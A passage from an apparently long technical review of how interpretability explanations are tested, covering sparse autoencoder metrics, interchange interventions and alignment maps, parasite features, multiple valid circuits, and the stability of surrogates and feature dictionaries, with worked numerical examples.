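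The last two metrics in the table, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, had more serious faults. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. When it removed 500 entries instead of the usual 10, better dictionaries tended to score worse. When targeted probe perturbation removed 50 or more entries, its score fell as training continued. Even its apparent success in the table is doubtful, because the original's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 between runs. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

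Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure in the audit and distinguished between autoencoders more clearly than any other metric. That makes it useful for monitoring training, but it does not measure whether the features are right.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit on image models. They compared trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. The untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on CKNNA, a metric of whether activations that are close together stay close in the code. One measure of whether each entry responds to a single concept barely changed between the three conditions. Another separated them on photographs of everyday scenes but not of birds.

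Two new metrics did separate trained from untrained autoencoders on both data sets. The first finds the entry, or small group of entries, whose activations best match a human label such as "striped belly". The second, TAPAScore, tests those entries on pairs of images that differ in one attribute. If an image editor changes a bird's belly from solid to striped, the entries for "striped" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. The score is the average change in the entries for the added attribute minus the average change in those for the removed one. This score was near zero for the untrained autoencoder and for random activations.

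TAPAScore and reconstruction also ranked dictionary sizes differently. For autoencoders trained on the everyday scenes, larger dictionaries consistently reconstructed the activations better, but with CLIP, one of the two image models, TAPAScore declined for three of the four designs once the dictionary became large. In the paper's example of the kind of mistake that image pairs can expose, the entry that best matched the label "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes in general, including one with no ball in view.

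These two metrics also have limits. Klotz and colleagues designed both the metrics and the test that the metrics passed. The metrics need human labels, so an entry for something real that nobody has labelled earns no credit. The edited images are also imperfect. The researchers rechecked a sample of bird images that their automatic filter had accepted and rejected about one in ten.

### How much this counts against the features

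Defenders of sparse autoencoders have mostly disputed what the results mean rather than whether they are correct. A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted the result for random networks but attributed part of it to the method used to score interpretability. The entropy results support this view, since the method gives higher scores to entries that respond to a single word. But anyone who accepts this defence can't also cite a high average interpretability score as evidence that an autoencoder has found learned features.

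Others defend autoencoders as useful. According to Chanin, the AxBench benchmark found them worse than simple prompting for steering a model's behaviour. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a paper written in reply, and according to that paper's title, autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Successful steering would show that a direction affects the model, which reconstruction cannot show. But it would not show that the direction is one of the model's own features, since the soft-frozen decoder edited facts as well as an ordinary autoencoder did.

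Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs", and Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well find meaningful features in trained networks. Their evidence supports this caution, since ordinary autoencoders did better than the baselines on most comparisons and trained networks produced abstract entries that random networks did not. Some entries are probably real features, but an average score can't show which ones.

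It is also unclear whether a network has one correct set of features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that separately trained dictionaries contain the same features. Even a feature that appears in every dictionary may describe the text rather than the network's computation. A trained network's activations contain much information about its input text, and an autoencoder can recover that information whether or not later layers use it.

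## Does testing a model's internal workings solve the problem?

Reconstruction scores compare an explanation with a network's activations without changing the network. A stricter test changes a value inside the network and checks whether the explanation correctly predicts the effect. A lookup table or a surrogate fitted to outputs makes no prediction about such changes, so an explanation that passes must do more than copy outputs. These tests exposed the circuits that had perfect fidelity but left out one of a network's two pathways.

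Researchers often use these tests to check causal abstractions, which are claims that a network implements a simpler algorithm. Work from 2025 and 2026 found that false claims can also pass. This happens mainly because researchers have to decide where in the network to look for each of the algorithm's variables, and in what form.

### Swapping values between inputs

The standard test is the interchange intervention, which uses two inputs called the base and the source. Researchers run the network on both, copy one internal value from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

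*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses two-digit addition as an example. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and sets a carry to 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9. For the base input, 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For the source input, 18 + 11, the carry is 0. If the source's carry replaces the base's, the algorithm's answer becomes 81. A network that computes the carry where the researchers think it does should also answer 81 after the swap.

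Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often this works:

accuracy = share of base–source pairs for which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's output after the swap.

The network's answers in this table are invented:

| Base | Source | Carry copied in | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 = 91 | 18 + 11 = 29 | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| 27 + 64 = 91 | 38 + 14 = 52 | 1 | 91 | 91 |
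| 23 + 45 = 68 | 38 + 14 = 52 | 1 | 78 | 68 |
| 23 + 45 = 68 | 18 + 11 = 29 | 0 | 68 | 68 |

The network matches the algorithm on three of the four pairs, so the accuracy is 75%. However, the source and the base have the same carry in two of the pairs, so a swap that never had any effect would still score 50%. This measure therefore needs a baseline, just as percentage agreement does.

### Alignment maps

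A network rarely stores a variable such as the carry in a single neuron, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to the algorithm's variable, copy their values from the source to the base, and convert the result back into activations.

Suppose the sum of two neurons' activations represents the carry and their difference represents something else. If the base activations are 3 and 1, their sum is 4 and their difference is 2. If the source activations are 5 and 5, their sum is 10. Copying only the sum into the base gives a sum of 10 and a difference of 2, which converts back to activations of 6 and 4.

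Researchers usually don't know the right map in advance, so they train one. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, adjusts the map so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then measure accuracy on new pairs. The network's weights stay fixed, but training still optimises the map to pass the test.

How much this matters depends on which maps are allowed. The simplest map leaves the neurons as they are and assigns whole neurons to each variable. A linear map, as in the example, makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of the old ones. Most studies use linear maps, and often only rotations, which turn the axes without stretching them. A non-linear map can itself be a neural network.

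### Why any algorithm can fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task can achieve perfect accuracy on every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
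3. At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. The paper proves that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet the second one, if rounding is ignored. The researchers also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third condition can fail because some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary, but earlier work found this is rare in practice.

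The addition example shows how the proof works. Each input has its own activations at a given layer, so those activations identify the input. The map can therefore give each input a code in which every coordinate identifies the whole input. Anyone who knew the code could work out the carry from any single coordinate, even if the network never computed a carry.

After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source, 18 + 11, and the others identify the base, 27 + 64. This mixed code never occurs in normal use, so the map can convert it back into any activations that normal inputs don't produce. The code contains everything needed to work out the algorithm's answer, 81, and the third condition guarantees that some activations make the network output "81". The map sends the mixed code to those activations, so the map computes the answer and the network only outputs it.

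Such a map would need complete information about the network and every input, which the paper describes as extreme overfitting. The theorem proves only that the map exists, so experiments were needed to test whether training could find it and whether it would work on new inputs.

### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

In the smaller of the paper's two main experiments, a network received four short lists of numbers and had to determine whether two comparisons, "the first list equals the second" and "the third equals the fourth", had the same answer. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the task almost perfectly. One candidate algorithm computed each comparison separately and then checked whether the two results matched.

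With linear maps, accuracy for this algorithm fell sharply in the third layer. A researcher might have concluded that the network computed the comparisons early and then discarded them. With non-linear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave evidence of where the network computed the comparisons.

The researchers then tried to align the algorithm with networks that still had random weights. Although these networks had learned no algorithm, the most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy in the best of five runs. Guessing would score about 50%.

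Training doesn't always find the maps that the theorem guarantees. Another candidate algorithm stored a copy of the first list and then computed the answer directly. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. When the researchers cut the training set from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, a non-linear map fitted more than 99% of them, which suggests that the map was too small to memorise the full set.

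The other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In each prompt, two people appear and one gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named.

Only the two larger models learned this task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size before any training. The researchers also followed the largest model through its training:

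- A map with eight layers was almost perfect throughout, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps.
- Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training.
- Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

The map needed for a high score therefore became simpler as the model learned. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to find, and that researchers could learn more from the simplest map that works than from the accuracy of a very flexible one. The paper doesn't offer a principled way to decide how simple the map should be.

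Two checks would have exposed the result for untrained models. One is to run the model without a swap. Because the map is reversible, replacing a value with itself leaves the activations unchanged, so an untrained model still gives its own answers, which are often wrong. This check doesn't help with the theorem, because the theorem applies to networks that already solve the task.

The other check is to test with new names. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. The perfect scores on untrained models probably depended on memorising names. A demanding test on new data can detect some false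 alignments that an ordinary split between training and test sentences missed here.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

The obvious remedy, allowing only linear maps, assumes that networks store variables linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites evidence that they sometimes don't. For example, language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers may miss variables the network uses if they allow only simple maps, but can find almost any variable in almost any network if they allow any map.

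A similar problem arose with probes, which are small models that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's activations. A complex probe can learn to compute the variable on its own, so its accuracy may not show that the network uses the variable. Researchers proposed limiting how much a probe can memorise, or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, but they never agreed on a solution. Interchange interventions seemed to solve the problem because they test whether a variable affects the output, but it returns when the map between variables and activations is flexible enough.

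Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they expect that researchers will have to weigh accuracy against the map's complexity.

They also provide some of the best evidence for linear maps. They trained small networks to check three comparisons, A, B and C, and answer "yes" if A and B were both true or B and C were both true. One algorithm works out "A and B" and "B and C" separately, then checks whether either is true. Another works out B and "A or C" separately, then checks whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer.

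The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. They then tested both algorithms on each network's second layer, where the training had placed the variables:

| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Accuracy of that algorithm, linear map | Accuracy of the other algorithm, linear map |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | about 100% | about 75% |
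| B, "A or C" | about 100% | about 65% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times. With non-linear maps, the differences almost vanished. The test favoured linear maps, however, because the researchers had trained each network to store the variables in particular neurons. It shows that linear maps can find variables stored in a simple form, but not that ordinary training produces networks that store them this way.

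### Several explanations of the same network

False or conflicting explanations also have sources other than flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied whether only one explanation would pass the usual tests. They used networks small enough to check a very large number of candidate explanations.

Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could instead check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true. The researchers counted 56 such algorithms that a network of this depth could implement.

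The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. The first started with circuits. They removed every possible combination of parts and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to label its neurons as logical operations that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

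The second search started with algorithms. The researchers tested two by trying different ways of matching groups of neurons to each algorithm's internal steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

The number of circuits overstates the disagreement, because two circuits that perform the same steps in slightly different places count as separate explanations, although many readers would consider them the same. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because the algorithms describe different internal steps and both passed a test designed to check those steps. The researchers also just assigned ranges of neuron activations to 0 or 1 instead of training a neural network as an alignment map.

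The same problem appeared in other networks. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the typical number of explanations grew rapidly:

| Search | Median with two neurons per layer | Median with five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Starting with algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

These figures leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and groups of neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. There may be more circuits than the researchers counted, because they only examined circuits that left out at least 30% of the network's parts.

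Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. The reason may be that a network with more to do has less spare capacity for duplicate pathways. If so, large models trained on many tasks might have fewer competing explanations per task, although they also have far more parts. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They couldn't search the whole network, and nobody can run an exhaustive search on a modern language model.

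One of several responses that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to accept that there may be many valid explanations, as long as each helps people predict or control the network. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that make identical predictions from different starting points. Accepting many explanations is reasonable for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. It is less helpful to an auditor who needs to know which steps the model takes, since two equally successful explanations can give conflicting accounts of those steps.

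Another response is to make the tests stricter. One way is to choose the smallest circuit, but that didn't single out one explanation in these experiments. The researchers see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to show that any part it leaves out has no effect. They also suggest judging explanations on several criteria at once, but acknowledge that even these measures might not leave a single explanation.

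### Parasite features

Limiting alignment maps to linear ones doesn't guarantee that a successful explanation is true either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe how a linear map can combine two unrelated parts of a network's activations into a single coordinate, called a parasite feature. One part distinguishes between inputs but doesn't produce the behaviour in question, while the other affects the output but doesn't depend on that distinction. The combined coordinate seems both to distinguish between inputs and to affect the output.

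In their thought experiment, a language model correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman but connects to nothing, so it can't affect the output. An alignment map can still make it seem as if gender controls the verb.

Let g be the gender neuron and n the model's own number direction, where a negative value produces "is" and a positive value produces "are". The map replaces g and n with two new coordinates, g + n and n − g. Apart from a change of scale, it only turns the axes by 45 degrees. The values here are invented:

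| Input | g | n | g + n | n − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man…" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman…" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| Base after copying g + n from the source | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |

Copying one coordinate from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man changes the verb to "are". The swap works because it moves half the difference in gender into the number direction, although gender never affects number in the model's own computation.

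The paper proves that such an invertible linear map exists if a network has one direction that separates the inputs and another that controls the output, as long as the inputs form tight enough groups. The two directions can be unrelated. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

The researchers then looked for parasite features in real language models. They used maps that rotate the activations and then apply a small linear map to two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1B, these maps made a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, they made the carry from one addition change the tens digit of another. Rotations alone worked less well in both cases.

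The gender result is easy to reject because nobody would expect a competent model to use this rule, and the model doesn't follow it without a swap. The addition result is more worrying because the model answers more than 99% of these sums correctly, and a researcher could reasonably expect it to compute a carry. An earlier benchmark had proposed the same algorithm.

The researchers give three reasons to think that the carry they found is a parasite feature:

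- They moved activations around within the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Moving in one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving at right angles to it changed the answer by ten. For a genuine feature, the choice between singular and plural verbs after singular and plural subjects, the same direction did both.
- Removing both coordinates reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. If the ones digits are random, about 45% of two-digit sums involve a carry, so a model that had lost track of it would make far more mistakes.
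- The researchers could use the same information about the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which has no role in ordinary addition.

The removal test isn't conclusive. Removing random pairs of coordinates left accuracy at 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points, so the drop to 98.8% may reflect a small real contribution. Language models can also compensate for the loss of a part they normally use. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that the model has no carry. The model may store one non-linearly somewhere else.

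### When different coordinates don't matter

Some disagreements between explanations are harmless. Two sparse autoencoders might represent the same concept with the same group of entries but divide it differently among those entries. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) worked out when such differences leave a causal abstraction intact.

They call each group of coordinates a block and assume that it represents one concept. They proved that researchers can rewrite the coordinates within any block, and reorder all the coordinates, without changing what an intervention on a whole block means, as long as the rewriting is reversible and researchers keep track of which coordinates belong to which block. Any other change of coordinates breaks at least one possible abstraction, though a particular abstraction may survive it.

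The paper illustrates the limit with two yes-or-no variables, each in its own block. Suppose a new representation replaces the first variable with the XOR of both and leaves the second unchanged. Setting the original first variable to 0 now means copying the second variable's value into the first block, so it is no longer a fixed setting of one block.

Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data. They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, then kept the four of those ten that reconstructed the data well enough. They chose edits to the reference autoencoder that changed one concept and translated those edits for the four others. The edited outputs were close to the correct ones, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012. The autoencoders' ordinary reconstruction error was about 0.008, so translating the edits added little error.

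This is an advance because researchers need only the right blocks, not a unique set of coordinates for every concept. But it is limited because the theorem assumes that they already know the blocks and have a correct abstraction. The experiment used labelled examples to match blocks with concepts, and autoencoders whose design matched the way the data had been generated. Researchers can't use the result to determine whether a carry they have found in a language model is genuine.

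### What high and low accuracy mean

A low interchange intervention accuracy suggests only that the model doesn't implement the explanation in a form that the map can capture. Rotations failed to align the carry with Llama-3.1-8B, which could mean that the model doesn't compute a carry or that it stores one in a way that rotations can't isolate. A poorly trained map can also produce a low score. In one of five versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, even a non-linear map failed to align the algorithm, although the model had learned the task. The researchers suspect that they hadn't trained the map well enough.

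A high accuracy shows that researchers can change the network's internal state in a way that reliably changes its output as the algorithm predicts, which output fidelity can't show. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network. Wu and colleagues made this argument in defence of distributed alignment search, after Makelov and colleagues showed that swaps can work by activating pathways that are normally dormant.

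Researchers need further assumptions to conclude that the network normally works this way. The network must store the variable in a form that the map can find without doing the computation itself. The map must also work on new cases, such as unfamiliar names, and the network must use the same pathway when nobody intervenes. Interchange intervention accuracy alone can't establish any of these assumptions, and even a perfect score doesn't rule out that another algorithm would pass too.

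## What does stability add, and when does it mislead?

When several explanations have equal fidelity, an explainer returns only one, and which one may depend on chance. Researchers can check this by running the explainer again under slightly different conditions. An explanation is stable if the result changes little, but it can be stable under one kind of change and unstable under another.

| What changes | Example | Possible measure |
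|---|---|---|
| The inputs, slightly | Add noise to each applicant's data | Change in fidelity |
| The random seed | Train a feature dictionary again from new starting weights | Share of features with a close match in the other dictionary |
| The sample of data | Fit a surrogate to different applicants | Overlap between rule sets, or variation in coefficients |
| The analysis | Disable parts of a network by another accepted method | Overlap between circuits, or how often the conclusion changes |

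### Calculating overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose that a bank fits two rule sets to the same model, using different samples of applicants. Both contain "income above 40,000" and "savings exceed the loan". The first also has "no missed payments" and "three years with one employer", while the second has "owns a home" and "aged over 30". They share two of six different conditions, so

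Jaccard index = 2/6 = 0.33.

Geng and colleagues' stability scores for LogicXGNN divide by the size of the largest set instead. That would give 2/4, or 0.5, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. Exact matching also counts near-matches as differences. If the second set contained "income above 41,000", the index would fall to 1/7, or 0.14, although almost nobody's income lies between the two thresholds.

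Two rule sets can each match 93% of the model's decisions but disagree about whether missed payments or home ownership matters. Their fidelity is equal, so it gives no basis for choosing between them, even though at least one is wrong about the model.

Instability can arise because the sample is too small to identify the best explanation, in which case more data will help. It can also arise because several explanations are equally good however much data there is, as with the circuits that were not identifiable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) points out that instability is consistent with such ties but doesn't prove they exist.

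### Surrogates that withstand small changes

Small changes to the inputs can expose a surrogate that matches the model only because two features are correlated. DFKI, a German research centre, describes a test that alters each input slightly and measures how much the surrogate's fidelity changes.

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, used a similar test to fit the surrogate in the first place. Their method, ROPE, looks for the surrogate E with the lowest value of

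average over inputs x of the largest L(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)) among the permitted changes δ.

A permitted change alters a few features by a limited amount, so the surrogate has to match the model B even at the worst nearby point. For numerical outputs, the researchers proved that if the error at that point is at most ε on average, a permitted change to any one feature moves the surrogate's output and the model's output by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. A surrogate that ignored an important feature would usually fail this test, because changing that feature would move only the model's output.

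The surrogates were fitted to a neural network's predictions for people in one place, then tested on people elsewhere. The table shows fidelity for two of the three data sets. The LIME surrogate combines several local explanations, and MUSE is an earlier method that fits rules without altering the inputs.

| Surrogate | Bail: original state | Bail: other state | School: original district | School: other district |
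|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| MUSE | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| ROPE, one logistic model | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Across all three data sets, fidelity fell by 0% to 7% for ROPE and by 12% to 23% for the earlier methods. But the school surrogate whose fidelity did not fall scored only 0.57 in both districts, the same as LIME after a 16% drop. A small drop is therefore useful only if fidelity was high to begin with. The version with several rule sets had both high fidelity and a small drop.

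ROPE's explanations also changed less when Lakkaraju and colleagues added noise to artificial data and refitted the explanations. Pairs of ROPE explanations were 18% to 21% more alike than pairs from the other methods. ROPE also did better when the "black box" was itself a readable set of rules, so the right answer was known. On the bail data, it recovered about six of the model's rules, compared with about four for MUSE. Rule recovery is better evidence than stability alone because it compares the explanation with the model's actual structure.

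### Resampling the data

Surrogate trees are sensitive to the sample because a different first question changes every branch below it. However, a surrogate's training data need not run out, since the model can label any number of artificial inputs. In *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018), the algorithm estimates the chance that a new sample would lead to a different question at each split, and generates more inputs until that chance is low enough. If n inputs leave a chance p and the target is α, the number needed is about

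n × (z(α) / z(p))²,

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 10%, a chance of 30% means that the algorithm needs about 6,000 inputs. A chance of 45%, which is almost a tie, means that it needs about 104,000.

Zhou and colleagues fitted 100 trees to the same random forest at each of three limits on the number of artificial inputs per split. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the limit was a million. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs, and raising the limit barely changed this. Measuring fidelity alone would therefore have given almost no sign that smaller samples were producing different trees.

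They then explained a forest that diagnosed severe depression from an 88-question survey of 836 patients. With up to 500,000 artificial inputs per split, 86 of 100 runs produced the same tree, which uses at most five answers from each patient. Because every run explained the same forest, the result is evidence of stability only across repeated explanations of that forest. The researchers did not test whether a forest trained on other patients would lead to a different tree.

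*SIRUS* (2019) presents another method, which builds rules from many trees. It produced more stable rules than single decision trees of similar simplicity, but took more computation. In one example, it returned 22 rules with a stability score of 0.66.

For linear surrogates, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, report stability beside fidelity. They select the most important features with SHAP and fit a linear model to the black box's outputs. They then use the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the original data with replacement, and refit the surrogate to each sample. For each new list of coefficients they calculate

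D = (distance from the original coefficients) / (length of the original coefficient vector),

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The dispersion score, BDisp, is the average of D, and the stability score, BStab, is the average of 1/(1 + D). Suppose that the original coefficients are 0.6 and 0.8, and two refits give (0.6, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.4). D is then 0.1 and 0.5, so BDisp is 0.3 and BStab is about 0.79.

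This procedure selects the features once and keeps them fixed, so it can't show whether another sample would have led to different features. A stable coefficient can also mislead. Kim and colleagues prove that the most important feature can have a coefficient of zero if its effect is symmetrical. For example, in the model 2(x₁² − 1) + x₂, where both features are independent and standard normal, x₁ has more than twice the SHAP importance of x₂. Yet with enough data, the linear surrogate's coefficient for x₁ will stay close to zero in every refit. Fidelity reveals the problem here, because the surrogate's R-squared is only 0.11.

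### Feature dictionaries from different seeds

Sparse autoencoders start from random weights, which are determined by the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seed. They matched the features of each pair one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched by encoder or decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

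In a dictionary of about 33,000 features from Pythia-160M, only 42% were shared between training runs. In one of about 131,000 from Llama-3-8B, 30% were shared. Even across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a clear description doesn't show that another training run would produce the same feature.

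Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training. Older designs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK, which may partly explain why earlier studies of smaller dictionaries found more than 90% of features in common.

Features that don't recur across dictionaries aren't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that the average feature had a match in about 75% of the others. Most features recurred either nearly always or hardly ever. The latter often responded to fragments of words. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower frequency.

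As a group, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same flat surface. Low overlap between individual features can therefore exaggerate how much two dictionaries disagree. Keeping only features that recur would also make real but rare features more likely to be lost, since stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment and unstable ones on 0.18%.

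### The same circuit under different tests

Researchers measure a circuit's fidelity by disabling the rest of the network, which they can do in several accepted ways. They can replace an activation with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on a different prompt. They can disable whole components or single connections, either at every position in the text or only at some.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) applied several of these methods to a well-known circuit in GPT-2. As in the sentences about Juana and Kristi, the model has to name the person who receives something. The circuit's fidelity is the percentage it reproduces of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. The original study reported 87%, but other methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A negative score means the circuit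 preferred the wrong name.

Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score. Suppose the model's preference is 2.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 1.8 and 0.3. Averaging the preferences before dividing the circuit's by the model's gives 1.05/1.05, or 100%. Dividing first gives 90% and 300%, which average to 195%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that extreme scores on single prompts usually occur when the model's preference is close to zero, so they don't necessarily mean that the circuit is bad.

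Some changes of method also change the question being answered. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network, built from a known program, in which one connection carried only information about each symbol's position. Replacing the connection's value with zero destroyed this information, so the connection counted as part of the circuit, but replacing it with the value from another input left the information intact, so the connection didn't count. Both results were correct for the test used. Disagreement between analyses is evidence of unreliability only if they address the same question.

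Another choice is whether to keep only the connections in the circuit or every outgoing connection from the components it includes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that the second, looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Analysis choices also affect which circuit researchers find. Méloux and colleagues tried seven search settings on a small Llama model that had to name a later year than the one in the prompt. Under six of the seven, the circuit's answers differed from the model's on 19% or 20% of inputs. Yet two of these six circuits, one with 10 connections and the other with 28, shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086).

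When the researchers resampled the data by bootstrap instead, the index averaged 0.56 across their models and tasks, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. But the bootstrap circuits also disagreed with the model on 44% of inputs on average, so many would have failed a fidelity test anyway.

### Explanation multiplicity

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of the same model. The study used GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences with names, and combined seven choices:

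1. the objective that guides the search for important connections
2. the method of disabling connections
3. the source of the replacement values
4. the metric for evaluating the circuit
5. the threshold that determines its size
6. the wording of the prompts
7. the random seed, which selects the prompts

Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of options taken from published implementations, and 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. A fixed program then used each circuit's size and the layers it mainly used to write a statement for the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next, from 28%, to late layers. Standardising the metric, the most influential choice,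 reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and about 18% of pairs matched a circuit of the smallest size with one of the largest. Such a pair can't have a Jaccard index above 0.001. Even among circuits of the same size, statements differed for 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contained some information about the model.

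Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable by comparing which prompts each one got right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, so they agreed hardly more often than by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits were not different versions of one mechanism.

This conclusion is weaker for the smallest circuits, which had 10 connections and made up a third of the total. Their accuracy was about 51%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, so many of them probably couldn't do the task. For the largest circuits, accuracy reached 95% and agreement 92%, so their low kappa reflects disagreement on only a small share of prompts. The study also covers only one small model and one task.

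### One mechanism or several?

Bayat Makou and colleagues reached a different conclusion by keeping the search method fixed and varying only the words in the prompts. They had five Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and searched for circuits separately with rarer and more common tokens. Even when the tokens were equally common, circuits from repeated searches had an average Jaccard index of only 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model.

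Yet circuits found with one group of tokens mostly worked on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests were capable of detecting a difference, since they found one in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules. The main exception was the largest model, where circuits for common tokens were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones, while circuits for rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on common ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-token circuits being larger and containing most of the common-token circuits' connections.

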